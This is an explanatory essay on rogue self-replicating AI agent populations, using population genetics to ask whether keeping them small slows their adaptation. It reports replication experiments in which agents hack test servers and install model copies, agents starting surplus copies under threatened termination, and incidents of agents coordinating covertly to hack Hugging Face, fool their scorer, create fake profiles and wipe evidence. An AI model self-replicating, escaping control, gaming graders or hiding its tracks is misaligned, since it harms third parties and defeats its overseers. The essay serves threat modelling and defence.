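# Keeping rogue AI populations small to slow their adaptation

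## Rogue AI populations and the case for keeping them small

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that run without authorisation and can add more active agents to the group. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions (running commands, opening accounts, sending messages) over many steps with little human direction. Nobody has yet documented a rogue population that sustains itself. Researchers take the possibility seriously because switching off one machine would not end such a population, and because the population could change as it spread. Agents that copied themselves faster, or lasted longer before removal, would make up a growing share of it.

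Defenders may never find every rogue AI agent, so one proposed defence is to keep the population small through repeated takedowns and by denying it computing power. Changes that help the agents would then arise rarely, and most would be lost by chance. This reasoning comes from population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited traits spread and disappear. It is an open question how far it applies to software.

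### What counts as a member

A member of the population is an active agent, meaning one that is running, has access to a model, and can help create more agents. An agent that earns the money to rent servers while another does the copying is helping in this sense. A stored file of weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) is not a member because it does nothing until something starts it, though a hidden file could restart a population that defenders thought they had removed. Counting machines would be a poor way to measure the population, because one server can run several agents and one agent can spread its work over several servers.

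Experimenters count copies in much the same way. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) scored an attempt as a success only when the copied model and its agent software were running and answering queries. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) also required the copy to respond.

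Agent designs differ greatly in how much they must copy to replicate. A self-contained agent has to copy its model weights, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model that Air and colleagues had their agents copy, and needs a machine with graphics processors big enough to run them. The essay *Personality self-replicators* (2026) describes a much lighter kind of agent, modelled on the open-source agent framework OpenClaw. Roughly 50 kilobytes of text give the agent its character and aims, free software runs it, and a model on some company's servers does the reasoning. Such an agent replicates by uploading a few text files to another server and starting the software there. However, it depends on the model's provider, the hosting company and whoever handles its money, and any of them can cut it off.

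### How copying leads to adaptation

Suppose an agent of this lighter kind passes a file of working notes to every copy it makes. In one copy, a changed line in the notes leads it to try different hosting companies first. If that copy passes the changed line to its own copies, it is a variant, meaning a copy that differs from its parent in a way its own copies inherit. An agent and all the copies descended from it, including variants, form a lineage.

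Most changes will have no effect or harm the agent. A few may keep an agent running longer before someone removes it, which gives it time to make more copies. Those changes then become more common in the population, even if no agent detected that they helped. This is natural selection, which requires only copying, inherited differences and unequal survival.

Suppose an ordinary agent leaves an average of 1.0 surviving copies per generation and the variant leaves 1.1. The variant's selective advantage, $s$, is the proportional gain in surviving copies per generation, here 0.1. The ratio of variants to ordinary agents then grows by a factor of $1 + s$ each generation. A variant that starts as one agent in a hundred makes up half the population after $n$ generations, where $1.1^n = 99$, so $n$ is about 48. That takes about two days if a generation lasts an hour, or about four years if it lasts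 a month.

Even in this toy case, chance can remove the variant long before generation 48, while only a handful of agents carry it. A variant is also beneficial only under current conditions, including the current defences. If the hosting company changes its rules, the once useful line may become a handicap.

### What AI agents had done by late 2026

The earlier measurement is RepliBench, a set of tests published in April 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It splits self-replication into separate skills: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy of the model to run on it, and keeping that copy running. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023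 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at getting money and computing power and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI judged at the time that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested the steps together, which RepliBench had not done. They instructed each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server on a test network and leave a working copy of a model running there.

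| Model | Weights copied | Working copy, refusals excluded | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 of 50 |
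| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |

The Qwen models' weights are openly downloadable. The Claude and GPT agents cannot access their own weights, which stay with their developers, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Their rows therefore measure skill at setting up a copy of another model, which is not self-reproduction in the full sense. Over all 124 runs, including those it refused, the larger Qwen model produced a working copy in only 7%.

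Breaking into the target was easier than leaving a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run but left a working copy in only two. Nearly all of the improvement between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, nine months later, was in copying.

A population also needs copies that go on to make copies. When Air and colleagues gave copies of the larger Qwen model new targets, 9% of non-refusing runs succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. The targets differed from step to step, so the decline does not show that the copies got worse. In a separate demonstration on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B with a single prompt. It produced a chain of three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then ended the run while the last copy was still able to continue.

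These rates would not hold on the open internet. Each target had one easy flaw and none of the defences a company would normally run, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Few servers have suitable graphics processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an agent can reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. But the newest model they tested dates from March 2026, and success rates had been rising steeply from one release to the next.

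There is less evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate than on whether they can. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 21 models in charge of a service on a computer cluster, under pressures such as heavy load or threatened termination, without telling them to replicate. More than half showed a marked tendency to start more copies than the job required. In the heavy-load test, Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated successfully in all ten trials, but only Qwen started too many copies, and it did so every time. However, adding copies of a service to a cluster that a model can already access is very different from taking over a stranger's server. Air and colleagues also note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations.

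Outside experts discussing the Palisade results in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals with AI agents. That changes who is likely to start a rogue population more than it changes the defender's problem, because criminals who release self-copying agents and then lose control of them also leave a rogue population behind.

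Outside planned experiments, agents have already broken limits set by their developers. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026. In one example, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites. According to Fortune (2026), AISI found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model during tests had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence.

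A break-out of this kind can end when the developer stops the agents. To escape for good, the agents would have to keep running on computing power outside the developer's control and replace the copies they lose. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic was warning that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, though Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considered the threat less novel than it seems.

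### The argument in six premises

*Personality self-replicators* advises stopping rogue AI agents early, since they may become much harder or impossible to remove once they begin to evolve. A further argument is that defenders should keep a population small even if they cannot eliminate it, because a small population will adapt slowly. This would give defenders time to find the agents, patch the weaknesses they exploit and remove them before their methods change. The plan would fail if agents could improve without waiting for useful variants to arise by chance, or if each takedown left behind only the agents that takedowns cannot reach.

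Written out, the argument has six premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Adaptation runs on inherited variants. The population changes because some copies differ from their parents and pass the difference on. *Personality self-replicators* points to a second process alongside this one: the agents are themselves problem-solvers, and one that meets an obstacle may work out a way round it on the spot. If most adaptation happens like that, and agents share their solutions, population genetics gives a poor estimate of its speed.

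2. The supply of beneficial variants grows with population size. Say one new copy in 10,000 carries a useful change. A population of 100 that replaces itself every generation then waits about 100 generations for the next such copy, while a population of a million gets about 100 of them in every generation.

3. Most new beneficial variants disappear while they are rare. A variant begins as a single agent, and someone may shut that agent down for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits. Take the variant that leaves 1.1 surviving copies on average. If the actual number varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution), the chance that it leaves none at all is $e^{-1.1}$, or one in three, and the survivors face a similar risk in the next generation.

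4. Defenders can hold numbers low for long enough. The speeds are not encouraging here. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per replication and set this against a median of 10 days for an organisation to detect an intrusion, a figure from the security company Mandiant. Ten days is time for at least 240 replications one after another. The scarcity of suitable machines may slow agents far more than detection does, in which case control over computing power would matter more than quick takedowns.

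5. The cuts do not leave adapted survivors. Hosting companies can shut down agents that run openly on ordinary rented servers. They have much less hold over an agent on a distributed network that no single company runs. If copies inherit their parent's choice of host, a takedown through hosting companies shrinks the population and at the same stroke raises the share of agents that the next such takedown will miss.

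6. A small population does limited harm while it lasts. For text-file agents this is fairly plausible, since the harms that *Personality self-replicators* foresees are scams, phishing, spam and stolen computing power, most of which grow with the number of agents at work. It is less plausible for agents built on the most capable models. The Mythos agents in AISI's tests attacked real service providers without first having to build up a self-copying population, and a defender who keeps the count low has done nothing about what each remaining agent is able to do.

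## Adaptation limited by the supply of new variants

In the 1920s and 1930s, R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out the mathematics behind the premises about the supply of useful variants and their loss by chance. Their successors worked out roughly how large a population can grow before the supply of variants is no longer a good predictor of the speed of adaptation.

The calculation uses the number of active agents, $N$, the chance that a new copy carries a beneficial variant, $U$, and that variant's selective advantage, $s$. Nobody has measured $U$ or $s$ for AI agents. The worked figures here assume $U = 0.00001$ (one copy in 100,000) and $s = 0.1$ to show how the delay depends on $N$, the quantity a defender can hope to change. For comparison, *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) reports experimental estimates of $U$ in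 bacteria between one in ten million and one in ten thousand, and typical advantages of 0.01 to 0.05.

### Why most useful variants disappear

Suppose the population stays at $N$ agents, and $N$ new copies replace the old agents each generation. If each copy has a probability $U$ of carrying a new beneficial variant, then $NU$ such variants arise per generation on average. With 100 agents and $U = 10^{-5}$, that is 0.001 per generation, or one every 1,000 generations.

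Most of these will come to nothing. Haldane calculated the odds in 1927, and UBC's *Probabilistic Model*, a teaching page from the University of British Columbia, goes through the reasoning. Let $P$ be the chance that a new variant's lineage lasts indefinitely. The lineage dies out if each of the variant's copies either leaves no copies or founds a branch that later dies out. The number of copies follows a Poisson distribution with an average of $1 + s$, and each copy has the same chance $P$ of founding a lasting branch. So the number of lasting branches averages $(1+s)P$, and the chance that there are none is $e^{-(1+s)P}$. This gives an equation with $P$ on both sides:

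$$P = 1 - e^{-(1+s)P}$$

When $s$ is small, $P$ is small too, and the right-hand side is close to $(1+s)P - P^2/2$. Dividing by $P$ and rearranging gives $P \approx 2s$. For a variant with a 10% advantage, this approximation gives a 20% chance of lasting, slightly higher than the 17.6% from the full equation.

The variant's odds of surviving are poor because chance affects how many copies a single agent leaves far more than the variant's advantage does. The variant leaves 0.1 more copies than its parent type on average, but the number that one agent leaves typically differs from the average by about one. Most losses come early. Under the same assumptions, two thirds of such variants are lost within five generations, three quarters within ten, and 82% eventually. A formula in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) implies that more than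 nine in ten of the variants still present after about 22 generations will never be lost to chance.

Biologists often call $2s$ the probability of establishment, meaning the chance that a variant becomes common enough to be fairly safe from dying out by chance. Krukov and de Koning (2019) object to this usage in *Haldane's Probability of Mutant Survival is Not the Probability of Allele Establishment*. In the example, a variant with five copies still has a 38% chance of vanishing, since all five branches can fail. With ten copies the risk is 14%, and with twenty it is 2%. More variants reach five or ten copies than go on to last, so a defender who sees a new type of agent on several servers can't yet conclude that it will last. In what follows, a variant counts as established only if its lineage lasts.

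Chance is much less likely to eliminate large improvements. Under Haldane's equation, a variant that doubles the number of surviving copies ($s = 1$) has an 80% chance of lasting. A change that lets an agent escape the main method of takedown could easily have an effect that large, so chance usually wouldn't remove it.

The factor of 2 also depends on how evenly agents reproduce. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula for the chance that a variant lasts when $s$ is small, $2s/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the number of copies that each agent leaves. For a Poisson distribution that variance is about 1. If nine agents in ten never find a usable machine and leave no copies, while the tenth finds a cluster and leaves ten, the average is still one copy per agent, but the variance is 9, and the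 chance that a variant with a 10% advantage lasts falls to about 2%. Very uneven reproduction would therefore help defenders. A population in which every agent splits in two loses fewer variants, and *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher) cites a chance of $2.8s$ for that case.

### The wait and the spread

If $NU$ beneficial variants arise in each generation and a share $2s$ of them last, the average wait for one that lasts is

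$$\frac{1}{2NUs}$$

generations. For 100 agents this is $1/(2 \times 100 \times 0.00001 \times 0.1)$, or 5,000 generations. Halving the population doubles the wait.

The variant then has to spread from one agent to all but one of the $N$ in the population. At a growth factor of $1+s$ per generation, this takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations, or 92 for a population of 100 with $s = 0.1$. Smith and colleagues give a more careful average of $2(\ln(sN) + 0.58)/s$, or 58 generations. It is shorter because the variants that survive tend to be those that happened to multiply faster than average early on.

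Adaptation is mutation-limited here because, whichever figure one uses, the spread takes less than a fiftieth as long as the wait before it. The population stays almost unchanged for thousands of generations, then a new variant takes over within a few dozen, and the cycle repeats. The speed of adaptation, or the average gain in $s$ per generation, is the size of each step divided by the wait, which gives $2NUs^2$. In this range, a defender who removes half the agents and keeps them out halves the speed.

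The rule holds only while each variant finishes spreading long before the next one establishes. Desai and Fisher put the time for a variant to grow to a large share of the population at about $\ln(Ns)/s$ generations, and the wait at about $1/(NUs)$, leaving out the factor of 2. Requiring the spread to be much shorter than the wait gives the condition

$$NU\ln(Ns) \ll 1$$

The advantage $s$ now appears only inside the logarithm, where it has little effect. Whether a population is small in the relevant sense depends mostly on $NU$, the number of new beneficial variants per generation, so a head count alone isn't enough to determine it.

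Park and colleagues simulated the change from one pattern to the other, using a $U$ of one in a million and an average advantage of 0.02. At 10,000 individuals the variants took over one after another. At 100,000, where $NU\ln N$ was 1.15, several types were visible at once and the takeovers had begun to overlap.

### What happens when variants compete

Above that range, useful variants hinder one another's spread. Suppose one agent acquires a change that helps it find hosting, and an unrelated agent acquires one that helps it avoid detection. If lineages do not exchange anything, no agent can have both changes until one of them arises again in the other's lineage. Until then, the two lineages compete for the same machines, and the progress of at least one will probably be wasted.

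This can happen in two ways. In the first, which Gerrish and Lenski analysed in 1998 under the name clonal interference, a moderately useful variant starts to spread, and then a more useful one arises elsewhere and displaces it. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) notes that beneficial mutations can lose to others even after they are too common for chance to matter. In the second way, the main subject of Desai and Fisher's analysis, a lineage picks up another useful variant before its first has finished spreading. Agents with two or three useful changes then outcompete those with one.

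In a large population the future belongs to these few front-runners. Nearly all new variants arise among the much more numerous average agents, whose descendants the front-runners will displace anyway. Adding agents therefore adds mostly wasted variants. It helps only indirectly, by lengthening the time the front-runners need to take over, during which they can extend their lead. Desai and Fisher find that the speed of adaptation is then roughly

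$$\frac{2s^2\ln(Ns)}{\ln^2(s/U)}$$

so it grows with the logarithm of $N$. A tenfold increase in the population adds a fixed amount to the speed, where in a small population it would have multiplied the speed by ten.

Bacteria behave in both of these ways. *Adaptation, clonal interference, and frequency-dependent interactions in a long-term evolution experiment* describes an experiment in which twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* have evolved for more than 25 years and 60,000 generations. Researchers tracked 42 known mutations through one population's first 20,000 generations, using samples frozen every 500 generations. Some mutations swept through the population, while others spread for a while in competing lineages. Sometimes several mutations rose to near-total frequency together, as expected if they were in the same successful lineage. These results support the general picture, but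 they can't be used to estimate $U$ or $s$ for software.

The logarithmic formula above assumes that lineages don't share improvements, which is a safer assumption for bacteria than for AI agents that can read each other's notes. In biology, sex allows such sharing by combining variants from different lineages in one individual. Park and colleagues recount an early comparison by Crow and Kimura in which the speed of adaptation in a sexual population stays proportional to $N$, even where the speed in an asexual population has stopped increasing with $N$. Later work found that the asexual speed keeps growing logarithmically, but that large populations still benefit from combining variants. A large rogue population whose agents shared useful changes could therefore adapt much faster than the formula implies.

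### Three populations compared

The table applies these results to populations of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, with $U = 0.00001$, $s = 0.1$ and no sharing between lineages. The third column gives the average time between successive useful variants once adaptation is under way.

| Agents | $NU\ln(Ns)$ | Generations per useful variant | At one generation an hour | At one generation a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
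| 100 | 0.002 | about 5,000 | about 7 months | nearly 14 years |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | about 130 to 170 | 5 to 7 days | 4 to 6 months |
| 1,000,000 | 115 | about 30 to 60 | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 2 months |

The first row gives the simple waiting time, and the condition for using it is easily met. The wait still depends on the details of reproduction. In Desai and Fisher's model, where a variant's chance of lasting is $s$ instead of $2s$, the wait is 10,000 generations.

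At 10,000 agents, the simple formula gives 50 generations, which is too fast because the second useful change has to arise among the descendants of the first, and these need time to become numerous. A formula that Park and colleagues derive from Crow, Kimura and Felsenstein adds about 76 generations for this growth, for a total of 126. Desai and Fisher's formula for medium-sized populations gives 169, mainly because it uses a lower chance that a useful change will last. Both totals are rough, since a population of this size is right on the boundary between the two patterns.

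For a million agents, the simple formula fails completely, predicting a new takeover every half a generation. A rough version of the logarithmic formula gives 31 generations between takeovers, and Desai and Fisher's more detailed version gives 61. Their derivation works best when the leading agents have many more useful variants than the average agent, and here they have only about two and a half more. The twofold difference between the two estimates is therefore a reasonable guide to their uncertainty.

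What the table implies for defenders is that the first large cuts buy little delay. Going from a million agents to 10,000 means removing 99% of the population, and it slows adaptation by a factor of somewhere between two and five. Removing 99% again, down to 100, slows it by a further factor of 30 to 40. The same pattern shows up in smaller steps. Halving a population of a million reduces its speed of adaptation by perhaps 5 to 10%, while halving a population of 100 cuts the speed in half. A defender who judged the policy by the results of the first campaign would probably give up too early. (The large cut may still be well worth making for other reasons, such as the harm that 990,000 agents would have done.)

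In very small populations, chance can also spread changes that make agents worse. By a standard approximation that Park and colleagues give, a variant with a 10% disadvantage has about a 3.5% chance of replacing all the others in a group of ten agents, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance in a group of 100. Harmful changes are normally far more common than useful ones, so a group held at around ten agents might get worse at surviving over time.

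The seven months in the first row is an average, and the wait for a rare random event varies widely. If an established variant is equally likely to arise in every generation, there is about a one in ten chance that one arises within the first 500 generations, which take three weeks at one generation an hour. A plan that needed the full seven months would fail more often than not.

How defenders keep the population small also affects how fast it adapts. A generation here is the average time before a new copy takes an agent's place. One generation an hour is close to the copying speed that Palisade Research measured in its laboratory tests, but agents in a population of constant size copy themselves only as fast as others disappear. In one population of 100, defenders might remove agents within an hour and the survivors replace them at once. In another population of 100, agents might last a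 day because there are no spare machines for new copies. Both have the same $N$, but the first makes 24 times as many copies per day and so tries out 24 times as many variants. Smith and colleagues make the general point that a shorter generation time makes a population more able to evolve. By this reasoning, takedowns could speed up adaptation if the agents are quickly replaced, while a shortage of machines reduces both the number of agents and how quickly they are replaced.

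### Which assumptions a defender can check

The derivation assumes that $N$ is constant, that variants arise at random, and that $U$ and $s$ are known and stay the same. A defender might be able to roughly estimate $N$ and the time between generations from the agents that investigators find, but $U$ and $s$ are harder to estimate.

A constant $N$ simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely in practice, since takedowns cause sudden falls and the survivors may then grow back. Smith and colleagues point out that the population size in standard models is an outside input, which would not fall however badly the individuals were doing. They also note that after a disturbance kills much of a population, selection favours types that reproduce fast and die young over slower types that leave just as many offspring in a lifetime. Selection could plausibly act this way after a mass takedown, but the waiting-time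 formula does not account for it.

The assumption that changes are random is also doubtful, because agents may design their own, which could make $U$ far higher than copying errors alone would. The calculation also treats agents of the same type as interchangeable, as does the version of the rule in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, which covers a wider range of ways to reproduce. Real agents would differ in their prospects for reasons they do not inherit, such as whether anyone is watching the server they run on. These differences make reproduction less even, which tends to lower a variant's chance of lasting.

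Desai and Fisher also assume that a variant's advantage doesn't depend on how common it is, on which other variants the agent carries, or on a changing environment. All three assumptions could fail for rogue agents. For example, using an obscure hosting company might protect an agent only until enough others do the same and the company notices. Defenders are also trying to change the environment.

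The most serious gap is our knowledge of $U$. Nobody can observe it directly, because most beneficial variants vanish within a few generations and investigators would mainly see the ones that lasted. Even for bacteria, which researchers can freeze, sequence and race against each other, published estimates span a factor of a thousand, and Park and colleagues warn that they depend strongly on assumptions about how the size of the advantage varies between variants. The delay is inversely proportional to $U$. At one generation an hour, the wait in a population of 100 falls from seven months to three weeks if one copy in 10,000 carries a useful change instead of one in 100,000. If one in 1,000 does, the wait is about two days, and 100 agents is no longer clearly a small population.

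## What varies and is inherited in a line of AI copies

Every estimate of how slowly a small population adapts depends on $U$, the chance that a new copy carries a useful change. In bacteria, such changes come largely from errors in copying DNA. Computers almost never make copying errors, so variation among AI agents has to come from another source. If it comes mainly from the agents' own work, halving the population may not halve the supply of useful changes.

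### Copies that add no variation

A model's weights are a file, and a copy of a file is normally exact. An agent that copies its weights, code and instructions unchanged adds a member to the population but no new variant. If all the agents do this, $U$ is zero, and a population of a million is no more likely to produce an improvement than a population of ten.

Copies of an AI come to differ when people or agents change the parts that are passed on. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists what an AI system could pass on: prompts, memories, tools, code, policies and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour). People or agents can change these by rewriting them, merging models, or fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further). An agent made only of text files can be changed in fewer ways, because a company owns the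 model it uses. When the company updates that model, every agent that calls it changes on the same day, without any lineage inheriting the change.

The number of agents can therefore greatly overstate the supply of variants. Suppose investigators find 1,000 agents, of which 950 start from the same fixed files and 50 rewrite their notes and pass them on to their copies. If all the agents copy themselves equally often, only one new copy in 20 could carry anything new. The other 950 agents still do harm, and they would also matter for adaptation if they could load an improved file from one of the 50.

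### Evolution through copying errors

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models could evolve the way bacteria do, through imperfect copying, using models small enough to rebuild in every generation. Each model outputs a string of text that serves as its genome. A computer runs the string as a program, which builds a new model and trains it to output the same string. Because the model picks each character with some randomness, it occasionally gets one wrong, and its offspring inherit the error.

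In the simplest version, 17 of 60 offspring over three generations carried errors, and every error was fatal. One error changed the name the new model was supposed to save itself under, so the computer never found it. Nearly any random change to a working program breaks it, so a high error rate can still mean a $U$ of about zero.

Hintze then made a version that read its settings, such as the size of the model and how fast it learned, from 48 lines where errors could not crash the program. An error there only raised or lowered a number. Hintze also made this version copy itself inaccurately on purpose, so that only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. He started a population of 100 agents and gave each the same computing budget, which it used first to train itself and then to produce offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

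Two variants produced that rise. One, in generation 2, made the model wider, and its carrier made 12 exact copies in 21 attempts, compared with the ancestor's 2 in 24. The other, in generation 3, raised the learning rate and brought the figure to 21 in 25. All 88 working agents in the final generation descended from both. These advantages were far larger than the 10% in the earlier worked examples, which helps explain why the rise took so few generations.

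Selection made copying more accurate in these populations, and more accurate copying produces fewer new variants, so $U$ is not a constant.

Hintze extended this to agents that passed on their weights directly. Each agent carried a program that copied the weights with small random changes, along with a set of rules for a simple game. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 agents at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled half of the game's trials correctly, and its descendants improved on average to only 57–60%.

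At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out through mutational meltdown, in which harmful changes build up faster than selection can remove them. Most of each agent's text was copying code, so most of the changes that had any effect damaged its ability to reproduce. Twelve other populations survived because they stopped varying. In nearly all their working agents, a stray comment mark had switched off the line that altered the weights. Those agents no longer produced broken offspring, so they took over. Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

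Chance can spread harmful changes through a rogue population of about ten agents, but mutational meltdown also requires error-prone copying. Agents that copy their files exactly, or keep a working backup, would avoid it.

One lineage did far better at the same game, in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its rules were a table of 64 letters. A routine in its training code made errors likely in those letters, changing about four per offspring, and left most of the copying code alone. At each step Hintze sampled 20 offspring and continued from the best scorer that could still reproduce. The lineage went from roughly chance performance to a perfect score in 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

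This was a population of one by the usual measure, but Hintze scored about 2,100 candidates. The weight-mutating populations had more agents and far more generations, but none came close to a perfect score. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including how they encoded the rules and chose parents, but Hintze attributes the success to varying only the useful part. An ordinary program that mutated the same table learned about as fast, so the language model contributed no special insight.

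These were tiny models that could do almost nothing except copy themselves and play a game. A real model can't write out everything it has learned as a string, so in this scheme it would have to pass on what it learned by generating text for its offspring to train on. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained models available, after fine-tuning it to output a genome. Training a child on two billion tokens (short pieces of text) took about two days on a rented high-end processor. The child copied the genome almost perfectly, but on seven standard tests it kept only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing.

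Training a better child on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training a hundred such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The model sizes also don't match, since the smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B. A capable rogue model would therefore almost certainly copy its weights exactly. It could then fine-tune the copy on a collection of texts that changes from parent to child, a route that Hintze discusses but did not test.

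### Agents that design their own changes

Hintze's results suggest that blind variation is a poor way for capable agents to improve. This supports the case for small populations only if agents have no better way, and the main objection is that they do. An agent could work out why a copy lost its server, write a change to prevent similar losses, test the change and pass it on.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model how passing on learned behaviour affects the speed of adaptation. In their model, conditions change, and a small share of the population, $q_0$, already behaves in the best way for the new conditions. With natural selection alone, the time to adapt grows in proportion to $\ln(1/q_0)$, because the well-suited agents must first become common. If there are none and no new variants arise, the population never adapts. If the other agents can learn and pass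 on what they learn, the initial share of well-suited agents no longer matters. When each generation closes a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, the gap halves in about seven generations, even if no agent was well suited at the start.

Searching speeds this up. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent generates several candidate changes, keeps the best and learns from there. On the easiest problems, one candidate per generation typically leaves about 37% of the gap open, and ten leave about 5%. On a hard problem, where no candidate can close more than a fifth of the gap, even a million candidates leave 80% of it open. More searching always helps in this model, but on hard problems the added benefit soon becomes small.

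The model favors the agents by assuming that every candidate is a step in the right direction. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, drops that assumption and finds that successive designs need not improve. They do reach the best attainable level if there is a limit to how successful a design can be and every design has some minimum chance of starting a line of identical descendants. Agents can easily meet the second condition by copying their files exactly, which lets them leave a working version behind when they try something risky.

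Some coding agents already modify themselves this way. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) picks an agent from an archive, lets it rewrite its own code, and adds the new agent to the archive or discards it. The agents can't change how the system chooses parents or maintains the archive.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that 49% of the agents' edits to themselves left a working agent on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, and 75% did on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises. When the original agent edited all the later ones, the rates were 33% on SWE-bench and 23% on Polyglot. Even the lowest of these rates is higher than the rate for random errors in Hintze's simplest program, where none of the 17 altered offspring worked.

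However, agents that keep working don't necessarily improve. In the same analysis, agents with higher scores did not make better edits, and the average change in score from an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. The agents were getting better at not breaking themselves, but their improvement was not accelerating.

Choosing well among proposed edits brings modest gains. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) used 96 tested edits to train a simple formula that predicts which new edits are worth pursuing. On programming problems set aside for the final test, agents running on GPT-4o solved 87.0%, against 84.2% when the formula used only the parent agent's score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 86.6% and 85.3%. Both models were well behind the best models of late 2026, so these gains are weak evidence of what the newest agents could do.

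In other systems, improvement depends less on copying. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task, without waiting for a new generation. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent edit itself after studying how an agent from another lineage handled the same problem, much as sex combines traits from different lineages in biology. It reports consistent gains from doing so.

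Even the weights can be changed deliberately. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), models write programs that alter the models' own weights. Each generation produces eight candidates, which are accepted or rejected based on their performance on a hidden set of 500 problems. A rogue agent could try something similar if it held its own weights, but not if it rented its model from a company.

### Trials as the supply of variants

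If agents design their changes, the number of new copies is the wrong thing to count. A more general measure is

$$\text{useful changes per day} = \text{trials per day} \times \text{success rate per trial}$$

In the special case of blind copying, every new copy is a trial and the success rate is $U$. This table uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. The first row keeps the earlier assumption that one copy in 100,000 carries a useful change.

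| Illustrative population | Trials per day | Success rate | Useful changes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 blind copiers, each making one copy an hour | 12,000 | 0.001% | 0.12 |
| One agent with computers to test on | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| One agent that can test only in real use | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 50 such agents that share their results | 50 | 2% | 1 |

On these assumptions, one well-equipped agent produces as many useful changes as nearly 1,700 blind copiers, and over three times as many as 500. Chance losses widen the gap. Only about one in five blind variants with a 10% advantage lasts, so 500 blind copiers would gain a lasting improvement roughly every six weeks. The well-equipped agent finds a useful change every two and a half days and can install it in 20 copies at once, which cuts the risk of losing it by chance to about 2%.

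The result depends heavily on how often designed changes help. If only one in 1,000 did, the same agent would match about 80 blind copiers. Nobody has measured how often such changes help an agent survive outside its developer's control. The published figures are for coding tests, which give a clear score.

Testing also takes time and money. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) identifies testing each change as the main bottleneck in self-improvement, and avoids it by having a language model judge which changes are better. It also finds that improved agent code transfers well between coding models, so one agent's discovery could help agents that run on other models.

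All this weakens the link between population size and speed of adaptation. Suppose one agent in a population of 500 has the machines to run tests and the others only copy their files. Removing half the agents at random has a 50% chance of leaving that agent in place, in which case the supply of designed changes stays the same. If any agent could run the tests given the machines, computing power limits the supply of designed changes more than the number of agents does.

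### Pooled discoveries on a message board

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly agents can share what they find. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they had a common interest in fooling the program that would score them.

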